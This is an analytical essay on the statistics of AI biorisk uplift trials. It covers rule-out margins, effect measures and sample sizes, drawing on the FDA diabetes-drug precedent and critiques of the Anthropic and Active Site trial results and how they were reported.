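Gupta and colleagues report no material uplift for biological or nuclear plans. Under their rule, this means only that the data didn't meet the criteria, which can also happen because a study is small or the estimate came out low by chance. To say that uplift is below the margin, they would need intervals that lie entirely below it.

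### How the FDA tested diabetes drugs for harm

Drug regulators have used rule-out tests on a large scale to assess safety. After concerns that some diabetes drugs increased cardiovascular risk, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted an advisory committee in July 2008. That December, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) recommended that companies show that a new drug for type 2 diabetes does not unacceptably increase this risk.

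The guidance defined "unacceptable" in two stages. Before applying for approval, a company was to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the drug with those in a control group. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug's benefits still justified approval, the company would generally need another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. Each stage is a rule-out test at a one-sided level of 2.5%.

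A drug could pass such a test and still look harmful, as the FDA recognized. It warned that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the confidence interval were below 1.8. An interval centred on 1.5 that ends at 1.8 starts at 1.25, so the same data would rule out an 80% increase in risk and show a statistically significant increase of at least 25%. The FDA therefore told companies to consider the whole interval as well as its upper end.

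The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance. In October 2018 the agency had asked its advisers to discuss both limits. According to Citeline's *Diabetes Drugs*, a trade press report, committee members urged it to move away from the two-step approach, even if that meant longer and broader trials before approval. None of the heart trials had found a higher risk of ischaemic events, which result from blocked blood flow, and some had found a lower risk.

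The 2020 document instead recommends a minimum amount of experience with each drug, including 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and 600 patients with established heart disease. In particular cases, a company may still have to record enough adverse events to "exclude a meaningful degree of risk". The FDA's website still marks this replacement as a draft, not for implementation.

This precedent supports using rule-out tests as a default that can be dropped once there is enough evidence. Companies did spend years ruling out a harm that didn't appear, but nobody knew that in 2008, and the trials supplied the evidence that let the FDA relax its demand. The trials also revealed benefits. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that they led the agency to approve two of the drugs, Jardiance and Victoza, for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death. The precedent is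 less helpful for deciding when to drop such tests for AI, because a run of safe models is weaker evidence about a more capable model than a run of safe drugs is about the next similar drug.

### Objections to rule-out tests

The most obvious objection is that rule-out tests require more and larger studies. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*, a review, links the demand for proof of heart safety to a significant increase in cardiovascular outcome trials. Tightening the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 means a trial must record about five times as many heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In an uplift study with a 10% control rate and a twofold margin, a rule-out test needs about 405 people per arm to have a 95% chance of clearing a model that adds nothing.

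That is a lot of volunteers, but a superiority test with 95% power against a doubling already needs about 290. Whichever test researchers use, they need a large sample mainly to keep the chance of missing a dangerous model small.

Secret AI use in the control arm is more serious because it makes a model more likely to pass. Suppose a model triples the success rate from 10% to 30%, and researchers test it against a threefold margin with 100 people per arm. If all participants follow the rules, the researchers will wrongly clear the model about 5% of the time. If one control participant in five secretly uses the model and gets its full benefit, the control rate rises to 14%, and the researchers will wrongly clear the model about 31% of the time. The significance level does not account for this, so a developer that wants credit for a passed test should publish what it found when monitoring the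 control arm.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommends observing in detail where participants get stuck. In its pilot, one of five control participants and three of five AI-assisted participants finished the task at the first attempt. The 95% interval for that risk ratio runs from roughly 0.45 to 20, so no test could have shown much about whether AI helped, and watching ten people closely was probably the best use of the study.

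But variation between people is a reason to report uncertainty, and an interval that wide does so. A developer still has to decide what to do with the model, and detailed notes don't show how large a difference chance alone could have produced. With these results, the model would not pass a rule-out test at any plausible margin, which seems right given that there were only ten volunteers.

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer that wants to pass can choose a generous margin. The invented trial had only 200 participants and still "ruled out" a fivefold increase. Drug companies seem to be tempted to do the same. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials* analysed the European regulator's advice to companies in 2008 and 2009, and found that the regulator recommended a stricter margin in 40% of its responses on margins. Some of those companies may simply have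 misjudged what the regulator would accept.

If researchers set a margin in percentage points and fewer events occur than they expected, the test becomes easier to pass, even if they chose the margin in good faith. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins from the observed event rates, and the outcome changed in one trial out of four.

A developer running a superiority test has the same freedom, less visibly, because it chooses the sample size. A margin is at least a published number that outsiders can dispute. If the developer also publishes the interval, outsiders can apply their own margin, so anyone who thinks a doubling matters can see that 2.98 is above 2. The better remedy is for somebody else to choose the margin, as the FDA did with 1.8 and 1.3.

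## Choosing an effect measure and a margin

A margin needs a unit as well as a size. In the invented trial, where 10% of the control arm succeeded, a margin of 10 percentage points and a margin of a doubling both put the threshold at a 20% success rate. If only 2% of the control arm had succeeded, the thresholds would be 12% and 4%, so a model that raised novices' success rate to 8% would exceed the doubling margin but not the 10-point margin. If 40% had succeeded, the doubling margin would be the more lenient one, with a threshold of 80% instead of 50%.

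### Counting successes

When each participant either succeeds or fails, researchers can report a risk difference, a risk ratio or an odds ratio. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, and the odds ratio divides the assisted arm's odds by the control arm's. For the invented trial, the odds ratio is (16/84) / (10/90) ≈ 1.7, slightly more than the risk ratio of 1.6.

| Success rate without and with the AI system | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
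|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% and 16% | 6 points | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% and 95% | 15 points | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The risk difference in the first row is only 0.4 percentage points, but if 1,000 people tried, that would mean five expected successes with the AI system instead of one without it. A model that raised the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, a 50-fold increase, would still fall within a margin of 10 points. If the control rate were 95%, no model could exceed that margin, because the success rate could rise by at most 5 points.

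The risk ratio has the opposite weakness when success is rare, because it is also 5 when the rate rises from one in a million to five in a million. One more success in the control arm can also halve it. If five assisted participants succeed in a trial with equal arms, the observed ratio is 5 with one control success and 2.5 with two. When success is common, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the control rate. If more than half of the control arm succeeds, no model can double the rate, so a large enough trial would show that any model's effect is below a twofold margin.

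The risk ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. In the third row, the AI system multiplies successes by only 1.2 but cuts failures to a quarter. The odds ratio avoids this problem, because swapping success and failure only inverts it, and it has no upper limit. However, people read it as a risk ratio. This makes little difference in the first row, but in the third row a reader would think that novices had become almost five times as likely to succeed.

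The expected number of extra successful attacks is the number of attempts times the risk difference for real attackers. This is a reason to use the risk difference, but the difference measured in a study may not match the one for real attackers. A study usually needs a task that some beginners can finish, which may be much easier than an attack. A gain of 6 percentage points on such a task is little help in predicting the gain on a task where the baseline success rate is one in a thousand. Risk ratios may carry over better, but that is also an assumption, and it can fail because success rates can't exceed 100%, which limits the ratio when the baseline is high.

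### Scores, expert bars and time

Many uplift studies score written work instead of counting successes. The standardised mean difference divides the gap between the two arms' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. This lets researchers compare trials that used different scales, but the result also depends on how much the participants' scores vary. If an AI system adds 10 points to everyone's score, the standardised difference is 2 among similar students whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, and 0.5 among a mixed group with a standard deviation of 20.

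A very low baseline inflates the standardised difference. If almost everyone in the control arm scores near zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 100, a gain of 4 points is a standardised difference of 2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, but these participants would still be near the bottom of the scale. At a very high baseline, scores cluster near the maximum, and a real gain in skill may not show.

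Researchers can instead count the participants whose work meets a threshold set by experts. This suits weapons tasks better than an average score does, because a plan that is 70% right may be useless. But if the threshold is 75 points, the count doesn't register a novice's improvement from 10 points to 70. If nobody meets the threshold, the trial can't distinguish a useless model from a fairly helpful one, and if nearly everyone does, the count can barely rise.

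Anthropic used a version of this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Ten biologists with PhDs each had up to 16 hours with the model to write a plan. Anthropic would have considered it notable if graders had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. However, a rule that a single success can trigger is more likely to be triggered in a larger study. If each participant has a 5% chance of producing such a plan, the chance that at least one does is 40% with ten participants and 92% with fifty. A developer could therefore make a reassuring result more likely by recruiting fewer people.

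Time saved is the natural measure when most people would finish even without AI. Suppose 90% of the control arm finish, in an average of ten weeks, and 92% of the assisted arm finish, in an average of two. The risk ratio for finishing is 1.02, which does not reflect the eight weeks saved. When few people finish, time saved is nearly useless, because those who gave up have no finishing time, and comparing only the finishers loses the benefit of random assignment.

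In June 2026, Anthropic reported a time saving from an exercise with Claude Mythos 5. Six two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, spent 16 hours designing a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Assuming eight-hour working days, the average estimate implies a 36-fold speed-up, and the range implies 20-fold to about 48-fold. But no team worked without AI, so these figures rest on the graders' estimates. The exercise did measure how teams with a specialist in plant disease compared with teams without one, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. That suggests that the model made up for missing expertise, although six teams is very few and the comparison doesn't measure uplift relative to internet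 access alone.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Developers rarely publish a margin alongside a result. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven companies. That company was Anthropic, which described its trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in its *System Card* (2025), the testing document released with the two models.

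Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a detailed plan for how a hypothetical adversary might acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric listing what a good plan should contain.

| Group | Average score | Gain over control | Ratio reported by Anthropic |
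|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged that uplift of 5 times or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. A result between these limits would be inconclusive.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is below the lower limit, so on a literal reading the model passed. Anthropic nevertheless called it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The interval around the ratio supports that judgement, but its width depends on what the "±" means, which Anthropic doesn't specify. With nine people per group, the 90% intervals are roughly these:

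| If "±" is | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation of individual scores | 1.9 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| half the width of a 95% interval for the average | 1.6 to 4.0 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| the standard error of the average | 1.0 to 6.3 | 0.7 to 4.4 |

The formula behind these intervals is only approximate for groups this small. The interval for Opus 4 contains 2.8 on all three readings, so a rule-out test would not have shown that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below it. The trial supports that conclusion comfortably on the first reading, only just on the second, and not on the third.

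### Five times 25%

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, pointed out that the upper limit, five times the control group's 25%, works out to 125%. This could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range. If 100% is the maximum, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4, so no model could have reached the limit, however dangerous it was.

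Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it calculated the alternative limit, a raw uplift of 0.8, so it is unclear whether that limit could be reached. Ho and Berg guess that raw uplift is the gain divided by the assisted group's score. A ratio of 5 then gives (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, so the two limits are the same and equally unreachable. If raw uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores, the assisted group would have needed to score 105%, which is also impossible. If it is the assisted group's own score, that group would have needed 80%, which is possible and corresponds to a ratio of 3.2.

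The objection affects only the upper limit. The lower limit, the one that mattered for clearing the models, is 2.8 × 25% = 70%, which participants could reach. Ho and Berg themselves thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. Outsiders could find the flaw in Anthropic's margin because Anthropic had published the margin. Ho and Berg also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear risk threshold for any of their individual tests.

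The problem may have arisen because Anthropic applied a ratio meant for one baseline to another. The company acknowledged that writing a plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also requires practical skill, materials and persistence. It said it adopted a "similar" threshold anyway to be conservative, which is reasonable if written trials exaggerate uplift. But if one real attempt in 200 succeeds, a fivefold rise takes the rate only to 2.5%, whereas if the control group already scores 25% on a rubric, a fivefold rise would require an impossible score of 125%. Using the same ratio is therefore conservative only when the control group's score is far below the maximum.

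Suppose the scores were probabilities of success, so that Opus 4 raised the rate from 25% to 63%. The risk difference would be 38 percentage points, the risk ratio about 2.5, and the odds ratio (63/37) / (25/75) ≈ 5.1. The risk ratio would be below the lower limit of 2.8, but the odds ratio would be above the upper limit of 5. For a rare event, an odds ratio of 5 is almost a fivefold increase, for example from 1% to 4.8%. Starting from 25%, the same odds ratio gives 62.5%, very close to the Opus 4 group's score.

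We can't conclude that Opus 4 crossed the upper limit, because rubric scores aren't probabilities and nobody has shown that AI multiplies the odds by the same factor on easy and difficult tasks. But a developer that announces a limit of "five times" without naming the effect measure could argue either that the model crossed it or that it didn't.

Ratios of rubric scores also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose the rubric had 100 marks, and the graders added 20 for things every participant got right. The averages would become 45 and 83 out of 120, a ratio of 1.8. If the graders instead removed 10 marks that every participant had earned, the averages would be 15 and 53 out of 90, and the ratio would be 3.5, above the lower limit, with no change in the model or the participants. The standardised mean difference is unaffected, because adding the same marks to everyone changes neither the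 gap between the averages nor the spread of scores. For Opus 4 it would be 2.9 if "±" is the standard deviation, and about 1 if it is the standard error.

The ratio of average scores can also be much smaller than the ratio of people who pass a high threshold. If individual scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13 points in both groups, half the control group and nearly all of the Opus 4 group would pass a threshold of 25%, a ratio of 2. At 50%, about 3% and 84% would pass, a ratio of around 31. At 80%, the calculated ratio is in the thousands, though a bell curve shouldn't be trusted that far from the average. If only excellent plans are dangerous, the 2.53 ratio of average scores could seriously understate the uplift. In the actual trial, however, every participant made at least one critical failure, so if the threshold was a plan without one, nobody in any group passed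 and the trial found no uplift.

### How Anthropic's margins changed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a harder trial for Claude Opus 4.5, in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task. Anthropic registered two criteria in advance, and meeting either would have been an important signal of increasing capability. The assisted group had to average more than twice the control group's score, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The results came close to both thresholds, with a score ratio of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 critical failures.

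The assisted group averaged 66.8%, 1.97 times the control group's average, which must therefore have been about 34%. A doubling would have required 67.8%, one percentage point more. With ten assisted participants and 11 controls, the trial was too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Three months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the same Opus 4.5 group's average as 61%, a change about six times as large as that one-point shortfall.

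This trial also shows how a ratio depends on its control group. Participants had four days, compared with two in the equivalent trial of Opus 4, and the control group did better with the extra time. Anthropic therefore compared each model with its own control group, which is the right method. But the ratio rose only from 1.82 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, while the gain in points rose from about 22 to about 33. Against the weaker control group from the Opus 4 trial, Opus 4.5's ratio would have been about 2.4.

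Anthropic's count of critical failures describes the quality of the assisted group's work. It doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out the control group. One advantage is that a weak or dishonest control group can't affect the count, but skilled participants could meet the criterion without the model's help.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed this criterion from fewer than 4.5 failures to fewer than 1.8. It cited further analysis and consultation with experts but didn't mention the twofold margin. The change made no difference to the result for Opus 4.6, whose group averaged 6.6 failures. In April the Claude Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which would have been an important signal under the November criterion. Anthropic instead compared it with 1.8, which it now called a "benchmark of notable capability".

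| Model | Numerical criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 failures | 1.97 and 5.8 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 1.8 failures | 6.6 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fewer than 1.8 failures | 4.3 | No, but it would have met the older limit of 4.5 |

A good argument for the stricter number is that any one critical failure is supposed to be enough to ruin the whole procedure, so a protocol with an average of 4.5 is far from working. Anthropic had also called the old criterion highly conservative in November and warned that it might change. But an early warning is meant to come before the danger does, and the company announced the new limit in the same document as the new result, without stating which came first. For Mythos Preview, the limit was at least public two months beforehand. A developer that moves a margin could remove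 most of the suspicion by reporting the next few results against both the old and new numbers.

Some of Anthropic's other criteria have no numerical margin. In a trial of creative biology with 20 PhDs, also in February 2026, Anthropic required a statistically significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The assisted group scored about twice as high as the control group, but the experts didn't broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. In the Mythos 5 exercise, Anthropic reported a 36-fold speed-up without a margin, so readers have to decide whether that is a lot.

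### Where a margin can come from

In principle, a developer can derive the margin from the harm society would tolerate. If attackers make *N* serious attempts a year and society will accept at most *T* extra successful attacks a year, the largest acceptable risk difference is *T*/*N*. With a baseline success rate *p*, the margin as a risk ratio is 1 + *T*/(*Np*).

Suppose *T* is 0.01, or one extra successful attack per century, and *p* is 1%. With one attempt a year, the margin is 1 percentage point, or a risk ratio of 2. With five attempts a year, it is 0.2 points, or a ratio of 1.2. Nobody knows the number of attempts a year, *N*, to within a factor of five, and AI might increase it by encouraging more people to try. This method also requires a risk model to relate success on the stand-in task to success in a real attack.

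Even so, this method has an advantage over the alternatives, because it makes people write down their assumptions so that others can criticize them. A developer that dislikes a result can still adjust *N* until the model passes, but outsiders will notice if it has published its inputs beforehand. Anthropic may have done something like this, since it attributes its limits of 2.8 and 5 to a "threat analysis". But it didn't publish the calculation, and Ho and Berg complained that readers couldn't tell where the numbers came from. Some inputs may be too sensitive to publish, but a developer could show those to an independent reviewer.

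A simpler approach is to ask experts how much uplift would worry them. They know about practical obstacles that no formula includes. But their answers are likely to depend on how the question is worded. From a baseline of 1%, "twice as likely to succeed" and "one more success per hundred attempts" describe the same uplift, but the first sounds more alarming. Even honest experts may also find the observed uplift less alarming once they have seen the results than they would have before. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking each expert separately, before the trial starts, for answers in both percentage points and ratios. They should publish the whole range of answers, because a single agreed number would not show how much the experts disagreed.

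A margin set as a share of the scale, such as the 10% used by Gupta and colleagues, requires no threat model and is easy to fix in advance. It is also the most arbitrary option, because whoever writes the rubric decides what 10% represents. Doubling the total marks by adding easy items that everyone gets right would shrink a 12-percentage-point difference to 6, below the margin. A plan that earns 10% more marks may also be no closer to working if the same critical failure remains. Researchers could make the margin more meaningful by having experts judge sample plans before the trial to find the score at which plans begin to look workable.

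Finally, a developer can borrow a convention, such as the FDA's limits of 1.8 and 1.3 on the cardiovascular risk ratio for diabetes drugs. This protects well against choosing a margin after seeing the data, but there is no particular reason why a margin that suited heart attacks should suit weapons. A 30% increase in the probability of a fairly likely catastrophe is intolerable, even though an 80% increase may be tolerable for a very unlikely event.

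Medicine has another convention that might transfer better. In non-inferiority trials, researchers often require a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's advantage over a placebo. An uplift study could add a third arm in which novices get help from a human specialist, and set the margin at half of the specialist's effect. A model with a smaller effect than that would be clearly worse than having an expert to call on, which is close to the threshold some policies are meant to describe. The choice of half is still arbitrary, and the specialist arm would add to the study's cost. But the margin would come from the same task, rubric and kind of participants as the result, so adding easy points to the rubric would not change the conclusion.

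## Sample size when success is rare

Once researchers have chosen a margin, they can calculate how many people they need. For a superiority test of two success rates, the usual formula is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where *n* is the number of participants in each arm. The inputs are:

- *p₀* and *p₁*, the success rates that researchers expect without and with the AI system. They have to guess both.
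- *z_α*, which depends on the significance level. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%, and larger for a stricter test.
- *z_β*, which depends on the power. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

The part in square brackets measures how much individual outcomes vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the expected gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

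Suppose a model doubles the success rate, and researchers want 80% power to detect this at a one-sided level of 5%:

| Success rate without and with the AI system | People per arm | Expected successes, both arms together |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 44 | 33 |
| 10% and 20% | 155 | 46 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 250 | 50 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,800 | 55 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 18,500 | 56 |

The number of participants a trial needs grows sharply as success becomes rarer, but the number of successes it needs levels off at around 50. When success is rare, nearly all the information about the ratio of success rates comes from the people who succeed, so a trial with hundreds of participants but only a handful of successes provides little information about that ratio.

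### The plan for the Active Site trial

This happened to the largest laboratory trial so far, which Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 at the research non-profit Active Site. Their 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, were to spend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). The tasks used low-risk materials and together served as a proxy for making a virus.

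To plan the trial, the researchers estimated a success rate for each task from pilot simulations. Multiplying the three rates would have given 13% for the control arm and 31% for the assisted arm. But they assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture were also more likely to succeed at virus production, which raised the figures to 18.8% and 40.4%. With 90% power and a one-sided significance level of 5%, the formula above gives 72 people per arm. A common variant, which uses the average of the two rates for the significance part of the calculation, gives 75, the number Hong and colleagues reported.

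| Task | Control arm: planned | Control arm: observed | Assisted arm: planned | Assisted arm: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planned control rate for cell culture was almost exactly right, but the planned rates for the other two tasks were more than three times the observed rates. At the planned rates, a trial of this size would have produced about 45 completions, but it produced nine.

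The researchers weren't unusually optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Entering their median predictions into the formula shows how much the required size depends on whom one asks:

| Source of the guess | Control arm | Assisted arm | People per arm for 90% power |
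|---|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 280 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 385 |

The superforecasters made the closest predictions, and a trial planned around them would have been almost four times as large. But Active Site didn't approach the forecasters until August 2025, the trial's last month, when it was too late to change the plan.

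Forecasters usually seem to overestimate effects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 100 research projects, 66 of which had results, and found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, though their average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. A planner can therefore use forecasts, but should shrink the predicted effect before calculating a sample size.

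### Nine successes

Five of the 76 control participants and four of the 77 assisted participants completed the core sequence. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value is 0.759, which is above 0.5 because the assisted arm did slightly worse. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points.

| Margin | Highest assisted rate it allows, from 6.6% | Upper end of the 95% interval | Ruled out? |
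|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 13.2% | 2.62 | No |
| Threefold | 19.8% | 2.62 | Yes, narrowly |
| Fivefold | 33% | 2.62 | Yes |
| 10 points | 16.6% | +6.9 points | Yes |

Even at the more lenient one-sided level of 5%, the upper end of the interval is about 2.3, so the data don't rule out a doubling. The models would therefore pass under a 10-point margin but not under a twofold one.

With so few successes, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", as Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its plain-language account of the trial. If two more assisted participants had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The interval also depends on the method used to calculate it. Hong and colleagues used Koopman's method, which works better for small counts than the logarithm method used for the invented trial. The logarithm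 method would have put the upper end at 2.83 instead of 2.62. Anthropic's lower limit of 2.8, which it set for written plans, falls between the two.

Five participants in the control arm succeeded, so the result would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 77 assisted participants had succeeded, a rate about 2.6 times the control rate. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that their study had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. With a control rate of 6.6%, these odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%.

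Statisticians often object to power calculations made after a trial, because a calculation that uses the observed effect only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by combining the observed control rate with stated effect sizes. Their figures fairly describe how little power the design turned out to have, but the confidence interval is more useful for judging the models.

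### How "no significant difference" gets misread

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the models provided "no significant uplift". That is true in the statistical sense, but the trial didn't show that the models gave no help worth worrying about, which is how many readers will understand the phrase. A model that doubled a novice's chances of success could easily have produced the same counts.

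Some wording in the trial paper is also stronger than the primary result supports. The abstract says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. The result supports this if "substantially" means threefold, but not if it means twofold. The discussion says that access to the models "did not improve" completion of the core sequence, although the same sentence adds that the small number of successes limits what can be learned. Active Site's own summary is closer to the evidence. It says that the data give "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

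The opposite misreading would be that AI made people worse. The two arms differed by one person.

The trial also did not refute everything the forecasters believed. Their median predictions of 12% and 27% imply a gain of 15 points, which is well outside the interval for the difference, but also a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval for the ratio. They clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were. The observed control rate has a 95% interval of about 3% to 15%, so the virologists' 30% was far too high. METR counts this baseline among the trial's main achievements, because experts had disagreed about it and future trials can now build on it. That seems right, and the baseline is arguably a firmer finding than anything the trial produced about AI.

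### Two changes to the analysis

Hong and colleagues originally registered a one-sided z-test, which relies on an approximation that works badly when there are few successes. Their statistical analysis plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test. They finalised the plan after the trial had started but before anyone analysing the data knew which participants were in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen the test because it favoured one side.

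Switching from the z-test to Fisher's test made no difference for the primary outcome, where the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.64. It did matter for cell culture, where 53 of 77 assisted participants and 42 of 76 controls succeeded. Fisher's test gives 0.059, just above the cut-off, while the original z-test would have given 0.042, just below it. The argument about small numbers didn't apply to this task, because 95 participants succeeded. The difference between 0.059 and 0.042 means little as evidence, but the z-test would have changed a headline that depends on the word "significant".

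The researchers also lowered the threshold for virus production to one fifth of the original amount. They did this after the trial but before unblinding, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original target, and they set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve. The shortage is a good reason for the change, and because the researchers were still blinded, they couldn't have chosen it to favor either arm. But the count of nine completions uses the easier threshold, and the count under the original one would have been nine at most.

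### Evidence from the individual tasks

If one outcome contains too little information, researchers can look at the parts. The control and assisted arms compared as follows:

| Task | Control | Assisted | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Doubling ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | Yes, but it was impossible anyway |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Yes, but it was impossible anyway |
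| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Yes |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | No |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | No |

The cell-culture row includes everyone who was randomly assigned, which Hong and colleagues call the full analysis set. They also analysed a per-protocol set, mostly people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that set, 51 of 64 assisted participants and 40 of 64 controls succeeded, a ratio of 1.28 with a p-value of 0.025. The result became significant although the ratio hardly changed. The exclusions removed 25 people, 21 of whom had failed, in nearly equal numbers from each arm, which made the remaining difference between the arms clearer. Because attendance may depend on how well people are doing, the full set is safer to rely on, and in it the evidence that AI helped with cell culture is suggestive.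 Assisted participants also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

To combine the tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model after seeing the results. It estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards each other, so that tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. For a "typical" task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. For the core sequence it gives 1.32, from 0.69 to 2.35. (It is a coincidence that 2.62 is also the upper end of the confidence interval for the primary outcome.)

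The pooled estimate draws on far more of the data than the nine completions alone, and it suggests that AI helps modestly. But it depends on the assumption that AI has similar effects on different tasks. If a model is very good at explaining cell culture but very bad at cloning, pooling the two tasks will make it look mediocre at both. Deciding on the threshold includes deciding whether a developer can rely on such an estimate.

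The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. The assisted arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. An ordinal regression, which compares how far people got instead of only whether they finished, takes this into account. The estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

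The 1.4-fold ratio is for success at a typical task, but *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, mistakenly describes it as an improvement in step-by-step advancement. The separate analysis of steps produced odds ratios, which are a different quantity.

Reaching a later step also doesn't always mean a participant is closer to succeeding. In molecular cloning, the assisted participants requested materials sooner than the controls, but they chose the right ones at about the same rate, and slightly fewer of them finished. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found in the transcripts that the models had often given incorrect advice. A participant who follows bad advice quickly will score well on early steps.

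### How many people it would take to rule out a doubling

Suppose researchers repeat the trial as a rule-out test with a twofold margin, and the AI system really adds nothing, so both arms succeed 6.6% of the time. The researchers want an 80% chance of ruling out a twofold increase at a one-sided level of 5%. They can calculate the required sample size in two ways.

The simple one treats the margin as a fixed difference of 6.6 points:

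n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ² = 6.18 × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / 0.066² ≈ 175 per arm.

The other works with the logarithm of the risk ratio:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2(1 − p) / (p × (ln 2)²) ≈ 360 per arm.

The two sample sizes differ because they come from different tests. The 6.6-point margin is fixed, whatever the control arm's success rate is. The log-ratio test compares the assisted arm with twice the control arm's actual rate, which is uncertain, and this uncertainty roughly doubles the number of people needed. If the policy concerns a doubling, the larger sample size is the right one to use.

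With a baseline of 25%, the log-ratio formula gives a sample size of only 77 participants per arm for ruling out a doubling. With a baseline of 6.6%, ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 76 per arm. Hong and colleagues' trial was about the right size for either purpose, but only about a fifth of the size needed to rule out a doubling from 6.6%.

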